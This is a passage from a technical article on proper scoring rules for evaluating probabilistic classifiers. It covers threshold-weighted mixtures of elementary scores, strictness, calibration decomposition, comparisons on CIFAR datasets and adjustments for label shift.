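Take a threshold between the two, with $q\le\theta<p$. The prediction $q$ leads the user not to act, at an expected loss of $2(1-\theta)p$. Predicting $p$ would have led them to act, at an expected loss of $2\theta(1-p)$. The difference is $2(p-\theta)$. If instead $p\le\theta<q$, the user acts when they shouldn't, and the same subtraction gives $2(\theta-p)$. Adding up over the affected users gives

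$$\bar S(q,p)-\bar S(p,p)=\int_{\min(p,q)}^{\max(p,q)} 2\,|p-\theta|\,w(\theta)\,d\theta .$$

Suppose the right probability is 0.7 and the classifier says 0.9. A user with a threshold of 0.8 acts when they shouldn't and loses 0.2 on average. A user with a threshold of 0.71 makes the same mistake but loses only 0.02, because at $p=0.7$ acting and not acting are almost equally good for them. Users with thresholds below 0.7 or above 0.9 lose nothing. If all thresholds are weighted equally, the total loss is $0.2^2=0.04$, the excess Brier score found earlier. With the log score's weights, it is 0.154.

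The formula also works when the weight is concentrated at single points. Zero-one loss has all its weight at 0.5, so predicting 0.4 instead of 0.7 raises the loss by $2\times0.2=0.4$, from 0.30 to 0.70. Predicting 0.9 adds nothing because 0.5 does not lie between 0.7 and 0.9. The rule with abstention has a weight of one half at 0.8, so predicting 0.9 adds $\tfrac12\times2\times0.1=0.1$, which matches the earlier table.

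Under Schervish's test, a proper rule is strict exactly when every interval of thresholds, however short, has positive weight. If every interval has positive weight, there is some weight strictly between any two different numbers $p$ and $q$. The integrand is positive there, so every wrong prediction has a positive penalty. If some interval has no weight, any two predictions inside it lead every user whose threshold has weight to the same action. The two predictions then have the same expected score, so the rule is not strict.

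No rule built from a finite number of thresholds meets this condition. For example, averaging the elementary scores at 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99 gives a rule that closely resembles the Brier score, but forecasts of 0.701 and 0.709 still get the same score. A rule that spreads its weight smoothly over only part of the range is non-strict for the same reason.

A rule can, however, be strict without a smooth weighting. For example, one can list the fractions between 0 and 1 and give the first a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. Every interval contains a fraction and so has positive weight, which makes the rule strict even though almost every individual threshold has zero weight. The condition for strictness in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, positive weight almost everywhere, is therefore sufficient but not necessary.

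The penalty integral also determines which pairs of wrong predictions two proper rules can rank differently. When $q$ moves further from $p$ in the same direction, the integral covers a wider range of thresholds, so the expected loss can't fall, and under a strict rule it must rise. Every strict rule therefore ranks 0.95 as worse than 0.9 when 0.7 is right. Two strict rules can rank wrong predictions differently only when the predictions are on opposite sides of the right one, such as 0.5 and 0.9 in the earlier example.

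A strict rule gives every wrong probability a positive expected penalty, but that penalty can be small. If the weighting is smooth, the penalty for a small error is roughly $w(p)\,(q-p)^2$. Predicting 0.71 when the true probability is 0.70 adds 0.0001 to the expected Brier score and about 0.00024 to the expected log score.

### Why the two tests agree

The curve $L$ of a mixture of elementary scores is the same mixture of their tents. Each tent is straight except at its peak, where its slope drops by 2, from $2(1-\theta)$ to $-2\theta$. The slope of $L$ therefore drops between any two points by twice the weight between them. A stretch of the curve is straight exactly when there is no weight under it, so the straight stretches Savage describes are the same intervals as the gaps in the weight that Schervish describes.

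If the curve is smooth, this gives the weighting directly:

$$w(\theta)=-\tfrac12\,L''(\theta).$$

The Brier curve $\theta(1-\theta)$ has second derivative $-2$, so its weight is 1 everywhere. The log curve has second derivative $-1/(\theta(1-\theta))$, which gives the weight found above. Each corner in a curve adds a lump of weight equal to half the drop in slope there. Kleinberg and colleagues use this step to break up any curve made of straight pieces. The abstention curve has slopes 1, 0 and $-1$, so it has two corners, each with weight one half.

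The weights also link the two halves of a scoring rule, the loss on positive cases and the loss on negative cases. Knowing $S(q,1)$ for every $q$ is enough to recover the weights, and the weights determine $S(q,0)$ up to a constant. Pruss (2026), in *A simple integral representation of single-event scoring rules*, gives a formula for this that needs neither derivatives nor continuity. Written for losses, with $q<1$ and a constant $C$, it is

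$$S(q,0)=C-\frac{q\,S(q,1)}{1-q}+\int_{1/2}^{q}\frac{S(u,1)}{(1-u)^2}\,du .$$

Any loss on positive cases that never rises with $q$ therefore has a matching loss on negative cases that makes the rule proper.

Absolute error is improper because no single weighting gives both its loss on positive cases, $1-q$, and its loss on negative cases, $q$. If the loss on positive cases is kept, the formula requires a loss of $-\log(1-q)-q$ on negative cases, which grows without limit as $q$ approaches 1. A forecaster who believes 0.7 then expects a loss of 0.36 from saying 0.7 and 0.49 from saying 0.9, so exaggerating no longer lowers the expected loss. The repaired rule is strict, and its weighting, $1/(2(1-\theta))$, puts more weight on high thresholds.

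A rule already known to be proper is strict exactly when every increase in $q$ lowers the loss on positive cases, because the loss stays the same only if the rule puts no weight on the interval that the increase crosses. This test can't show that a rule is proper, since absolute error passes it but is improper.

### Three scales for the same weights

Authors scale the elementary scores differently, so the same rule appears with different weights. The table gives the weights that produce the binary Brier score and the log score under each scale.

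| False alarm | Miss | Weight for the Brier score | Weight for the log score | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2\theta$ | $2(1-\theta)$ | $1$ | $1/(2\theta(1-\theta))$ | *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* |
| $\theta$ | $1-\theta$ | $2$ | $1/(\theta(1-\theta))$ | Gneiting and Raftery; *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* |
| $1/(1-\theta)$ | $1/\theta$ | $2\theta(1-\theta)$ | $1$ | Ferrer and Ramos |

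The first scale is convenient because uniform weight gives exactly the Brier score. Kleinberg and colleagues use "V-shaped" rules as building blocks, which differ from the elementary scores on the first scale only by terms that depend on the outcome. The formulas in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* need two small corrections. The weight is half the second derivative of the convex function, not the full second derivative as the paper has it, and the convex function the paper gives for threshold $\theta$ belongs to threshold $1-\theta$.

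Without the factor 2, the uniform average is half the Brier score. *A Consequentialist Critique* uses this second scale but states that the average equals the Brier score. Suppose a classifier always predicts 0.7 for an event with probability 0.7. Users with thresholds below 0.7 act and lose $0.3\,\theta$ on average, while the others lose $0.7(1-\theta)$. The average over all thresholds is $0.0735+0.0315=0.105$, but the Brier score is 0.21. The paper's proof of a more general version ends with twice the average, so the 2 is missing only from the statement of the theorem. The error doesn't affect which classifier ranks first, but anyone who reads the Brier score as the average loss gets twice the correct value. Gneiting and Raftery's Brier score sums over both classes, which doubles it again, so its uniform weight on this scale is 4.

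The third scale differs from the first by a factor that depends on the threshold. Ferrer and Ramos take it from work by Brümmer in 2010, in which an error on a class has a cost of $1/a$ and the values of $a$ for the two classes add up to 1. If $a$ is the value for class 1, a miss has a cost of $1/a$ and a false alarm has a cost of $1/(1-a)$, so the cost threshold is $\theta=a$. For the doctor with a threshold of 0.2, the costs are 5 for a miss and 1.25 for a false alarm, compared with 1.6 and 0.4 on the first scale. The ratio is 4 in both cases, so the doctor makes the same decisions, but both costs are 3.125 times as large on the third scale.

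That multiplier is $1/(2\theta(1-\theta))$, exactly the log score's weighting, so uniform weight on Brümmer's scale gives the log score. Ferrer and Ramos report that the Brier score comes from a Beta(2,2) weighting, which has the hump-shaped density $6\theta(1-\theta)$. This is three times the table's Brier weighting of $2\theta(1-\theta)$, so integrating with it gives three times the Brier score, which ranks classifiers identically.

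So "all thresholds count equally" describes the Brier score on one scale and the log score on another. The phrase has a definite meaning only once someone has decided how much errors matter to users with different thresholds. The first scale fixes the sum of each user's losses from a false positive and a false negative, while Brümmer's lets the larger loss grow without limit as the threshold approaches 0 or 1. The test for strictness is the same on every scale, because multiplying the weights by a positive function doesn't change which intervals of thresholds have zero weight.

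### More than two classes

Savage's description carries over to $K$ classes almost unchanged. The minimum expected loss $L$ is now a concave surface over the simplex, the set of all probability distributions over the classes (a triangle for three classes, a tetrahedron for four). Each prediction has a flat tangent plane, and the height of the plane above the corner for class $i$ is the loss when class $i$ occurs:

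$$S(\mathbf q,i)=L(\mathbf q)+\sum_{j=1}^K \frac{\partial L}{\partial q_j}(\mathbf q)\,(\delta_{ij}-q_j).$$

Where the surface has a crease, any plane that touches it there from above can be used. Waghmare and Ziegel explain that the rule is strict exactly when $L$ is strictly concave. The surface $1-\sum_j q_j^2$ gives the Brier score, and $-\sum_j q_j\log q_j$ gives the log score. Zero-one loss has the surface $1-\max_j q_j$, which with three classes consists of three flat faces that meet along creases.

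With more than two classes, a rule can be strict in some directions but not others. Suppose there are three classes and the binary Brier score is applied only to the probability of class 1. The surface that plots a truthful forecast's expected score against the class probabilities curves as the probability of class 1 changes, but is straight when probability moves between the other two classes. The rule therefore gives (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) the same score, so it is non-strict even though every threshold for class 1 has positive weight.

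The spherical score is strict. Its loss is $-q_i/\lVert\mathbf q\rVert$, where $\lVert\mathbf q\rVert$ is the length of the vector $\mathbf q$, so its expected loss is $-\mathbf p\cdot\mathbf q/\lVert\mathbf q\rVert$. This is lowest only when $\mathbf q$ points in the same direction as $\mathbf p$. Because the entries of a distribution add up to 1, two different distributions never point in the same direction, so every prediction other than $\mathbf p$ has a higher expected loss.

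Schervish's description is harder to extend to more than two classes. Some rules do reduce to two-class problems. The $K$-class Brier score is a sum of binary Brier scores, one for each question "is it class $j$ or not?", and each of these is a uniform mixture of elementary scores. But three-class zero-one loss isn't such a sum. Its surface has a crease where the probabilities of classes 1 and 2 are equal and highest, while a sum of one-class terms can have creases only where a single class's probability is constant. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a forecaster can do at least as well as the constant base-rate forecast under every bounded sum of one-class rules and still do much worse than that forecast under another proper rule.

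Brümmer's construction, which Ferrer and Ramos summarize, also covers $K$ classes. An error on class $i$ has loss $1/((K-1)a_i)$, where the positive numbers $a_1,\dots,a_K$ add up to 1. A user with these losses chooses the class with the largest $q_i/a_i$. Averaging the users' losses uniformly over all such $a_1,\dots,a_K$ gives the $K$-class log score, so this strict rule is again a mixture of non-strict ones, each with $K$ actions.

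Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, with four or more classes, no family of bounded rules described by a fixed, finite number of parameters can generate every bounded proper rule as a mixture of its members. The theorem assumes that the minimum expected losses and their slopes vary fairly regularly with the parameters (piecewise locally Lipschitz) and that the mixture has finite total weight.

The proof uses surfaces that can't be split into simpler ones. With two classes, these are the tents, each identified by a single number, its threshold. With four classes, Kleinberg and colleagues construct unsplittable surfaces from decision problems in which two of the actions each share a border with all the others. There can be any number of other actions, and each one adds parameters, so no fixed number of parameters covers all the surfaces. An evaluator who has checked every cost threshold has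 checked every proper rule for two classes, but for four or more, no family with a fixed number of parameters has mixtures that produce every proper rule, though Savage's test for strictness still applies.

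## What does a non-strict rule miss when the application is uncertain?

A non-strict rule leaves some wrong probabilities unpenalized. With two classes, these are the errors that affect only users whose cost thresholds have no weight in the rule. If no such user will ever rely on the classifier, the omission is harmless. Ferrer accepts the expected cost of Bayes decisions as a measure of probabilities only when the application is well defined and will not change. She names four situations that call for a strict rule:

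- the application is still undecided;
- the classifier has more than one possible application;
- class frequencies may vary, which changes the right probabilities themselves;
- people want to read the outputs as probabilities.

### Two classifiers with the same error rate

Suppose half of all cases have a reference probability of 0.02 and the other half 0.8. Classifier A outputs these values, while classifier B outputs 0.4 for the first group and 0.6 for the second. With a cutoff of 0.5, both assign the first group to class 0 and the second to class 1. Both are wrong in 2% of the first group and 20% of the second, so each has an error rate of 11%.

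Another user has a threshold of 0.1, with a score of 0.2 for a false alarm and 1.8 for a miss. With A, this user acts only on the second group. The expected score is $0.02\times1.8=0.036$ in the first group and $0.2\times0.2=0.04$ in the second, so the average is 0.038. With B, the user acts on everyone, because the forecast of 0.4 for the first group is also above 0.1. The expected score in the first group rises to $0.98\times0.2=0.196$, and the average rises to 0.118.

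| Cost threshold | Acts on, using A | Acts on, using B | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | second group | both groups | 0.038 | 0.118 |
| 0.3 | second group | both groups | 0.074 | 0.354 |
| 0.5 | second group | second group | 0.110 | 0.110 |
| 0.7 | second group | neither | 0.146 | 0.246 |
| 0.9 | neither | neither | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| All thresholds equally (Brier score) | | | 0.090 | 0.182 |

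Overall, 41% of cases belong to class 1, so a user with a threshold of 0.1 and no classifier would also act on everyone. B therefore does not reduce this user's expected loss, while A cuts it by about two thirds.

B leads to worse decisions than A for thresholds between 0.02 and 0.4 and between 0.6 and 0.8, which make up more than half of the range. An evaluator who tested only at 0.5 or only at 0.9 would find a tie. The Brier score includes the affected thresholds, and B's score is about twice A's. Their log scores also differ, at 0.299 for A and 0.555 for B.

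### Undecided and multiple applications

An evaluator who doesn't know the threshold can treat it as random. If $f(\theta)$ is the probability density of the threshold, the expected loss from predicting $q$ when the outcome is $y$ is

$$\int_0^1 S_\theta(q,y)\,f(\theta)\,d\theta .$$

This is Schervish's mixture with $f$ as the threshold weighting, so it is strict if $f$ is positive over the whole range. *Cost-Sensitive Classification with Cost Uncertainty* applies the same idea to training. It models uncertain error costs with several families of distributions, including the Beta family, which gives cross-entropy, squared error and zero-one loss as special cases.

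Ferrer's first condition is a little too broad. An evaluator who doesn't know the exact threshold but is certain it is below 0.3 can set $f$ to zero above 0.3, and the resulting average is not strict.

Uncertainty matters most when the evaluator has to choose a classifier before the misclassification costs are settled. Suppose A and B have the same error rate, so the evaluator picks B because it is cheaper to run. If the threshold later turns out to be 0.3, B's expected loss is 0.354, compared with 0.074 for A.

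A classifier can also have several users. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* gives the example of prostate cancer screening, where a missed cancer can be fatal and a false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. Patients weigh these harms differently, so one screening model has to work at many thresholds.

Users may also differ in their available actions. Suppose a user can refer a case to an expert at a loss of 0.1. With A, the user decides the cases in the first group and refers those in the second, for an average loss of $(0.02+0.1)/2=0.06$. With B, the user refers every case and loses 0.1, the same as with no classifier. If the list of users is short and fixed, the evaluator could compute one elementary score for each user. A strict rule also covers users not on the list.

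### Outputs that people read as probabilities

Sometimes the predicted probability is used directly, not to trigger an action. A doctor may tell a patient the number, or another program may use it in a calculation. A doctor relying on B would tell patients in the first group that their risk is 40% when it is 2%.

Or suppose a hospital adds up the outputs for 1,000 patients, 500 from each group, to estimate how many have the disease. A's outputs add up to 410, which is the correct expected number. B's add up to 500, including 200 for the first group, where the expected number is 10. A and B still have the same error rate, but a strict rule gives A a better expected score.

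### Miscalibration away from the tested threshold

B is miscalibrated, because class 1 occurs in only 2% of the cases to which it gives 0.4. Miscalibration affects an elementary score only if the threshold lies between the predicted probability and the observed frequency. Here that means between 0.02 and 0.4, so the score with threshold 0.5 is unaffected.

Overconfidence and underconfidence can leave the error rate unchanged. For example, doubling the log-odds of every prediction turns 0.6 into 0.69 and 0.8 into 0.94 but moves no prediction across 0.5. With more classes, raising all the probabilities to the same positive power and rescaling them to add up to 1 can change the probabilities but not the top class.

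Ferrer shows this in a simulation with ten classes and 100,000 cases. She generated the data, so she can calculate the right probabilities. Raising them to the power 0.2 makes them severely underconfident. She divides each score by that of the best system that ignores the input, so a value of 1 means the classifier does no better than that system. The normalized error rate stays at 0.25, but cross-entropy rises from 0.13 to 0.57 and the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.70. For a user who can abstain at a loss of 0.1, the normalized loss rises from 0.14 to 0.93, so the classifier loses nearly all its value to that user.

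Modern classifiers are "often poorly calibrated", according to *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of nearly 2,000 experiments on correcting classifiers' probabilities after training.

### Splitting a strict score into calibration and discrimination

The average loss of a classifier has two parts. Let $r$ be the frequency of class 1 among the cases that receive the output $q$. The average loss on those cases is $\bar S(q,r)$, which equals the minimum expected loss $L(r)$ plus the excess loss from predicting $q$ when $r$ is right. Averaging over all outputs gives

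$$\mathbb E[S(q,y)]=\underbrace{\mathbb E[L(r)]}_{\text{discrimination}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E[\bar S(q,r)-L(r)]}_{\text{calibration}} .$$

The first term is the loss that would remain after replacing each output with the frequency observed for it. It is low when the outputs separate the classes well. The second term is the loss due to miscalibration.

Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proves this for any finite number of classes and splits the first term again. It equals the loss from always predicting the overall class frequencies ("uncertainty") minus the improvement that comes from telling cases apart ("resolution"). For the binary Brier score, with $\pi$ as the overall frequency of class 1, the full formula is

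$$\mathbb E[(q-y)^2]=\pi(1-\pi)-\operatorname{Var}(r)+\mathbb E[(q-r)^2].$$

In the example, $\pi=0.41$, so the uncertainty is 0.242. The resolution of both A and B is 0.152. A and B have the same discrimination under every proper rule because each classifier's output identifies the group. The table adds a third classifier that always outputs 0.41.

| Classifier | Error rate | Brier score | Discrimination term | Calibration term | Expected calibration error |
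|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.02 and 0.8) | 0.11 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0 | 0 |
| B (0.4 and 0.6) | 0.11 | 0.182 | 0.090 | 0.092 | 0.29 |
| Always 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0 | 0 |

Under a strict rule, the calibration term is zero only if the classifier is calibrated. The same decomposition holds for a non-strict rule, but a miscalibrated classifier can also have a calibration term of zero. Classifier B's calibration term is 0.080 under the elementary score at 0.1 and zero under the error rate.

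### Why not rank classifiers by calibration error?

Because the error rate can miss miscalibration, an evaluator might add a separate measure of calibration. Ferrer and Ramos object to using such measures to compare classifiers. As in the earlier two-group example, ranking by calibration error would favor the constant classifier. Here it would rank above B, even though B is at least as good at every cost threshold and better at thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6.

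Reporting the error rate alongside the calibration error doesn't show which classifier to choose when one has the lower error rate and the other the lower calibration error. A strict scoring rule combines both kinds of fault in a single score, but their relative weight depends on which strict rule the evaluator picks, and some users may still be better off with the classifier that scores worse.

*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists as a drawback of the Brier and log scores that each "mixes calibration and accuracy". This is a fair criticism if the goal is to diagnose a classifier's faults, but the mixture is an advantage when choosing between classifiers, because poor calibration and poor accuracy both harm users.

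Ferrer and Ramos do see a use for calibration measures during development, because miscalibration and poor discrimination have different remedies. A developer can often fix miscalibration by adding a function that converts the classifier's outputs into better probabilities, while poor discrimination usually requires a better classifier.

### Calibration loss

The split depends on the frequency $r$ for each output, which a test set rarely provides. If every case has a different output, the observed frequency for each output is 0 or 1, so the discrimination term is zero, as if the classifier separated the classes perfectly.

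Ferrer and Ramos avoid this with a measure they call calibration loss. The evaluator fits a recalibration function $c$, preferably on cases outside the test set, and compares the average test scores before and after applying it:

$$\text{CalLoss}=\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^N S(\mathbf q_t,y_t)-\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^N S\bigl(c(\mathbf q_t),y_t\bigr).$$

Dividing the calibration loss by the first average gives the share of the loss that recalibration removes. Their preferred recalibration function multiplies the logarithms of the probabilities by one constant, adds a separate constant for each class, and converts the results back to probabilities that add up to 1. For B, such a function can turn 0.4 into 0.02 and 0.6 into 0.8. The calibration loss is then 0.092, about half of B's Brier score.

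Calibration loss depends on the recalibration function, and a bad one can make it negative. In a simulation with 400 cases, Ferrer and Ramos recalibrated by sorting outputs into bins and replacing each with the class frequency in its bin. This overfitted and worsened outputs that were already calibrated. Expected calibration error relies on the same binning, which users normally fit on the test data itself. With more than two classes, it also uses only the probability of the top class. Calibration loss uses the full distribution, and its size is the improvement a developer would get from that particular recalibration function.

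Recalibration doesn't add information that the classifier's outputs lack. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) quantifies the excess loss from decisions that use approximate probabilities, before and after recalibration.

### Disagreements on real data

Ferrer and Ramos also compared the measures on real classifiers for images, speech and text. The clearest disagreements come from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, image datasets with 10 and 100 classes respectively and 10,000 test images each. The table shows results for three neural networks before recalibration. Scores are normalized so that 1 is the score of the best system that ignores the image. The abstention column is for a user who loses 1 for an error and 0.1 for abstaining.

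| Dataset | Network | Error rate | Cross-entropy | Cost with abstention | Share of cross-entropy due to miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.406 | 17% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG19 | 0.068 | 0.153 | 0.486 | 32% |
| CIFAR-10 | RepVGG-A2 | 0.053 | 0.092 | 0.309 | 20% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-20 | 0.315 | 0.266 | 0.918 | 9% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG19 | 0.264 | 0.392 | 1.583 | 37% |
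| CIFAR-100 | RepVGG-A2 | 0.227 | 0.200 | 0.728 | 1% |

On both datasets, VGG19 has a lower error rate than ResNet-20 but a higher cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100, VGG19 mislabels about 26% of the images, compared with 31% for ResNet-20, so it is clearly the better network by accuracy alone. But for a user who can abstain at a loss of 0.1 per image, following VGG19's probabilities loses about 0.158 per image, which is worse than abstaining on every image. Following ResNet-20's probabilities loses about 0.092, slightly less than always abstaining.

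Recalibration leaves VGG19's normalized error rate on CIFAR-100 almost unchanged, at 0.266, but roughly halves its normalized cost with abstention, from 1.583 to 0.804. Its cross-entropy falls from 0.392 to 0.247, close to the recalibrated ResNet-20's 0.243. Most of VGG19's large deficit in cross-entropy therefore came from poor calibration, which the error rate did not reveal. The remaining gap is a weak basis for ranking the two models, since it is small and the results table has no confidence intervals.

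The error rate and cross-entropy sometimes agree. RepVGG-A2 has the best results on every score in the table, so choosing a model by any of them would lead to the same choice. The error rate can also reveal miscalibration that pushes outputs across the threshold. Ferrer and Ramos used the language model GPT-2, with no examples in its prompt, to judge whether texts were positive or negative. Recalibration cut its error rate from about 41% to 16%.

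Two other results support Ferrer and Ramos's case against ranking classifiers by calibration error. On CIFAR-10, the recalibrated ResNet-20 has a lower expected calibration error than the original RepVGG-A2 (0.8% vs. 3.2%). But RepVGG-A2 has a lower cross-entropy (0.092 vs. 0.101) and does better on all three decision costs they tested.

The other result comes from a system that judges whether two recordings have the same speaker. Its normalized cross-entropy was 1.966, about twice what it would have been if the system had ignored the recordings, and recalibration reduced it to 0.008. Miscalibration therefore accounted for 99.6% of the loss, but the expected calibration error was only 8.6%. The GPT-2 classifier had a higher expected calibration error, 27.3%, even though miscalibration accounted for less than half of its cross-entropy.

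### What researchers report

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* surveys 2,610 papers from the 2024 ICML (machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (health) conferences. Among papers with binary classifiers, accuracy appeared in 55.8% at ICML, 61.3% at FAccT and 33.6% at CHIL, where AUC was the most common measure at 78.8%. The Brier score appeared in fewer than 15% of papers and log loss in fewer than 5%.

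Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model, coded the papers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, then rechecked only those that Haiku had identified as containing binary classifiers, so the recheck could not recover any that Haiku had missed. People checked only "a handful" and found the coding of accuracy and AUC reliable.

The figures for strict scores are less certain, and their exact percentages deserve little weight. Haiku was instructed to look for the Brier score, but the list of permitted names for its final summary included mean squared error and cross-entropy, not the Brier score. Still, the gap between accuracy and the strict scores is probably too large for coding errors to explain.

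The survey also covers only one year. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026), a later guide to many of the same measures, uses constructed scenarios and includes no literature survey.

A non-strict rule would be reasonable if researchers chose its costs to suit a known application. But Ferrer (2025) observes in *No Need for Ad-Hoc Substitutes* that machine-learning papers rarely use expected cost in its general form. Many of the same researchers train with cross-entropy, a strict rule, but choose the final model by accuracy.

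## Why do changing class frequencies favour a strict rule?

The right probability for a case depends partly on how common each class is. Developers often train a medical classifier on about equal numbers of sick and healthy people, and a clinic then uses it where one patient in a hundred is sick. The classifier's predicted probabilities of sickness are then too high. A simple correction fixes this, but it moves the cutoff for acting to a different part of the classifier's output range. A score with one fixed threshold may not have tested the classifier there.

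### Label shift

Label shift is a change in the class frequencies, or priors, while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. For example, a disease may become rarer while causing the same symptoms.

Let $\pi_0$ be the old prior of class 1 and $\pi$ the new one. Bayes' rule gives the odds of class 1 for an input $x$ in the old population:

$$\frac{P(y=1\mid x)}{P(y=0\mid x)}=\frac{P(x\mid y=1)}{P(x\mid y=0)}\times\frac{\pi_0}{1-\pi_0}.$$

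The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio, which tells how much more often the input occurs in class 1 than in class 0. Label shift leaves it unchanged and replaces only the prior odds. If $q$ was the right probability before the shift, the right probability $q'$ afterwards satisfies

$$\frac{q'}{1-q'}=\frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}.$$

So the correction multiplies the predicted odds by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old. A fall in prevalence from 50% to 1% divides the predicted odds by 99. An output of 0.9 has odds of 9, which become 1/11, or a probability of 0.083.

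A user with cost threshold $\theta$ should act when $q'>\theta$. In terms of the original output, that means acting when $q>t$, where

$$\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\times\frac{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

With equal error costs, $\theta=1/2$ and the first factor is 1. For a classifier built at 50% prevalence and used at 1%, the second factor is 99, so $t=0.99$. The user should treat original outputs between 0.5 and 0.99 as negative, although an evaluator who measured the error rate at a threshold of 0.5 counted them as positive.

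Unequal costs can offset part of the shift. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) assume, for syphilis testing, that a missed case is 30 times as costly as an unnecessary treatment. The threshold odds are then 1/30, and at 1% prevalence the cutoff on the original output has odds of 99/30, or a probability of about 0.77.

### Three classifiers that tie at 50%

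Suppose a scan has three possible results. A strong sign of disease appears in 50% of sick people and 0.1% of healthy ones, a weak sign in 40% and 4%, and no sign in 10% and 95.9%. At 50% prevalence, the correct probabilities of disease are 0.998, 0.909 and 0.094. The table compares a classifier that outputs these values with two that each output one wrong value. The last column assumes equal error costs and corrected outputs.

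| Classifier | Strong sign | Weak sign | No sign | Error rate at 50% prevalence | Log score at 50% prevalence | Error rate at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Right** | 0.998 | 0.909 | 0.094 | 7.05% | 0.236 | 0.60% |
| Overconfident | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.094 | 7.05% | 0.280 | 4.16% |
| Underconfident | 0.980 | 0.909 | 0.094 | 7.05% | 0.240 | 1.00% |

All three classifiers have the same error rate on the balanced test set because every output is on the right side of 0.5. At 1% prevalence, the overconfident classifier still flags people with a weak sign, because its output for them is 0.996 and the new cutoff is 0.99. Nearly all of those people are healthy, so its error rate is four times that of flagging nobody. The underconfident classifier's output never exceeds 0.99, so it flags nobody and is useless to this user.

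The correction can't repair these mistakes. For a weak sign, the overconfident classifier's odds are 25 times too high at 50% prevalence, and they remain so at every other prevalence. Only the right probabilities optimize a strict rule, and the correction keeps them right for any new prior. Wrong probabilities can also minimize the error rate at 0.5. The strict log score separates the three classifiers here, although it penalizes the underconfident one only slightly.

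### If the new prior is known

An evaluator who knows the new prior doesn't need a strict rule. They can make the test set represent the new population by weighting each positive case by $\pi/\pi_0$ and each negative case by $(1-\pi)/(1-\pi_0)$. For a shift from $\pi_0 = 50\%$ to $\pi = 1\%$, the weights are 0.02 and 1.98. The evaluator then corrects the outputs for the new prior, applies the user's threshold and averages the weighted losses.

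The evaluator needs to both reweight the cases and correct the outputs. With reweighting alone, the right classifier flags everyone with a weak sign and appears to have an error rate of 4.16%. With correction alone, it appears to have an error rate of 25%, because half the test cases are sick and it flags only half of those.

After both steps, the penalty is 1.98 for a false alarm and 0.02 for a miss. The elementary score at $\theta=0.99$ gives the same penalties when applied to the original outputs. The error rate in the new population is therefore a non-strict score on the old data, with the threshold moved from 0.5 to 0.99.

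Ferrer makes the same adjustment in the formula for expected cost, replacing the test set's class frequencies with those expected in use and keeping the measured error rate for each class. This avoids discarding or duplicating test cases. She also shows that with two classes, the class frequencies and costs reduce to a single parameter once the expected cost is normalized. For example, 1% prevalence with equal costs is equivalent to 50% prevalence with a false alarm 99 times as bad as a miss. Ferrer and Ramos note that the cross-entropy and the Brier score can also take the expected class frequencies as parameters, so the adjustment works for strict rules too.

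Reweighting can make the result noisy. In a test set with 1,000 healthy people, an average of one will show a strong sign. In about 37% of such test sets, no healthy person will show one, and the evaluator will estimate the right classifier's error rate at 0.50%. If three healthy people show one, the estimate rises to about 0.80%.

### If the new prior is unknown

When a classifier will be used in a few settings with known class frequencies, Flores and colleagues suggest averaging its performance across those settings. Otherwise, the evaluator can average over a continuous range of plausible class frequencies, but the result depends on how a uniform distribution over that range is defined.

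Take a balanced test set and equal error costs. By the argument above, the error rate at prevalence $\pi$ is the average elementary score at threshold $1-\pi$. If every prevalence from 0 to 1 counts equally, every threshold counts equally too, and the average is the Brier score. If equal steps in the log-odds of the prevalence count equally, each small step $d\pi$ has weight $d\pi/(\pi(1-\pi))$, which is twice the log score's threshold weighting. Adding up the elementary scores therefore gives

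$$\int_0^1 S_{1-\pi}(q,y)\,\frac{d\pi}{\pi(1-\pi)}=2\,S_{\log}(q,y),$$

where $S_{\log}$ is the log score.

The log score is the total error over all class balances, giving equal weight to equal intervals of log-odds. It is a total rather than an average because the range of log-odds is infinite, and no uniform probability distribution can cover it. Class frequencies between one in ten million and one in a million count about as much as those between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. Flores and colleagues consider this range too broad to be clinically useful.

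AUC might look like a simpler answer, since it doesn't change under label shift. But AUC is 0.94 for all three classifiers in the table, because they rank the scan results in the same order. Flores and colleagues also show that the AUC of a calibrated classifier is its average accuracy over a spread of class balances, which comes from the classifier's own outputs. Two classifiers are therefore averaged over different populations, neither of which anyone chose. (The printed theorem has an extra factor of one half, which would give a perfect classifier an AUC of 0.5.)

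### Averaging over a range of priors

The evaluator can often at least bound the prior. Flores and colleagues average over prevalences from a lower bound $a$ to an upper bound $b$, uniformly in log-odds. They prefer log-odds because the frequency of a disease can differ between populations by orders of magnitude. On this scale, one in a thousand is about halfway between one in a hundred and one in ten thousand.

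For equal error costs the calculation is short. The evaluator reweights the test set to 50% prevalence, corrects the outputs to match, and moves any output outside the interval from $1-b$ to $1-a$ to its nearer end. Call the result $\hat q$, and let $\Lambda$ be the log-odds of $b$ minus the log-odds of $a$. The average error rate over the range is the mean over the reweighted cases of

$$\frac{2}{\Lambda}\log\frac{1-a}{\hat q}\ \text{ if } y=1,\qquad \frac{2}{\Lambda}\log\frac{b}{1-\hat q}\ \text{ if } y=0.$$

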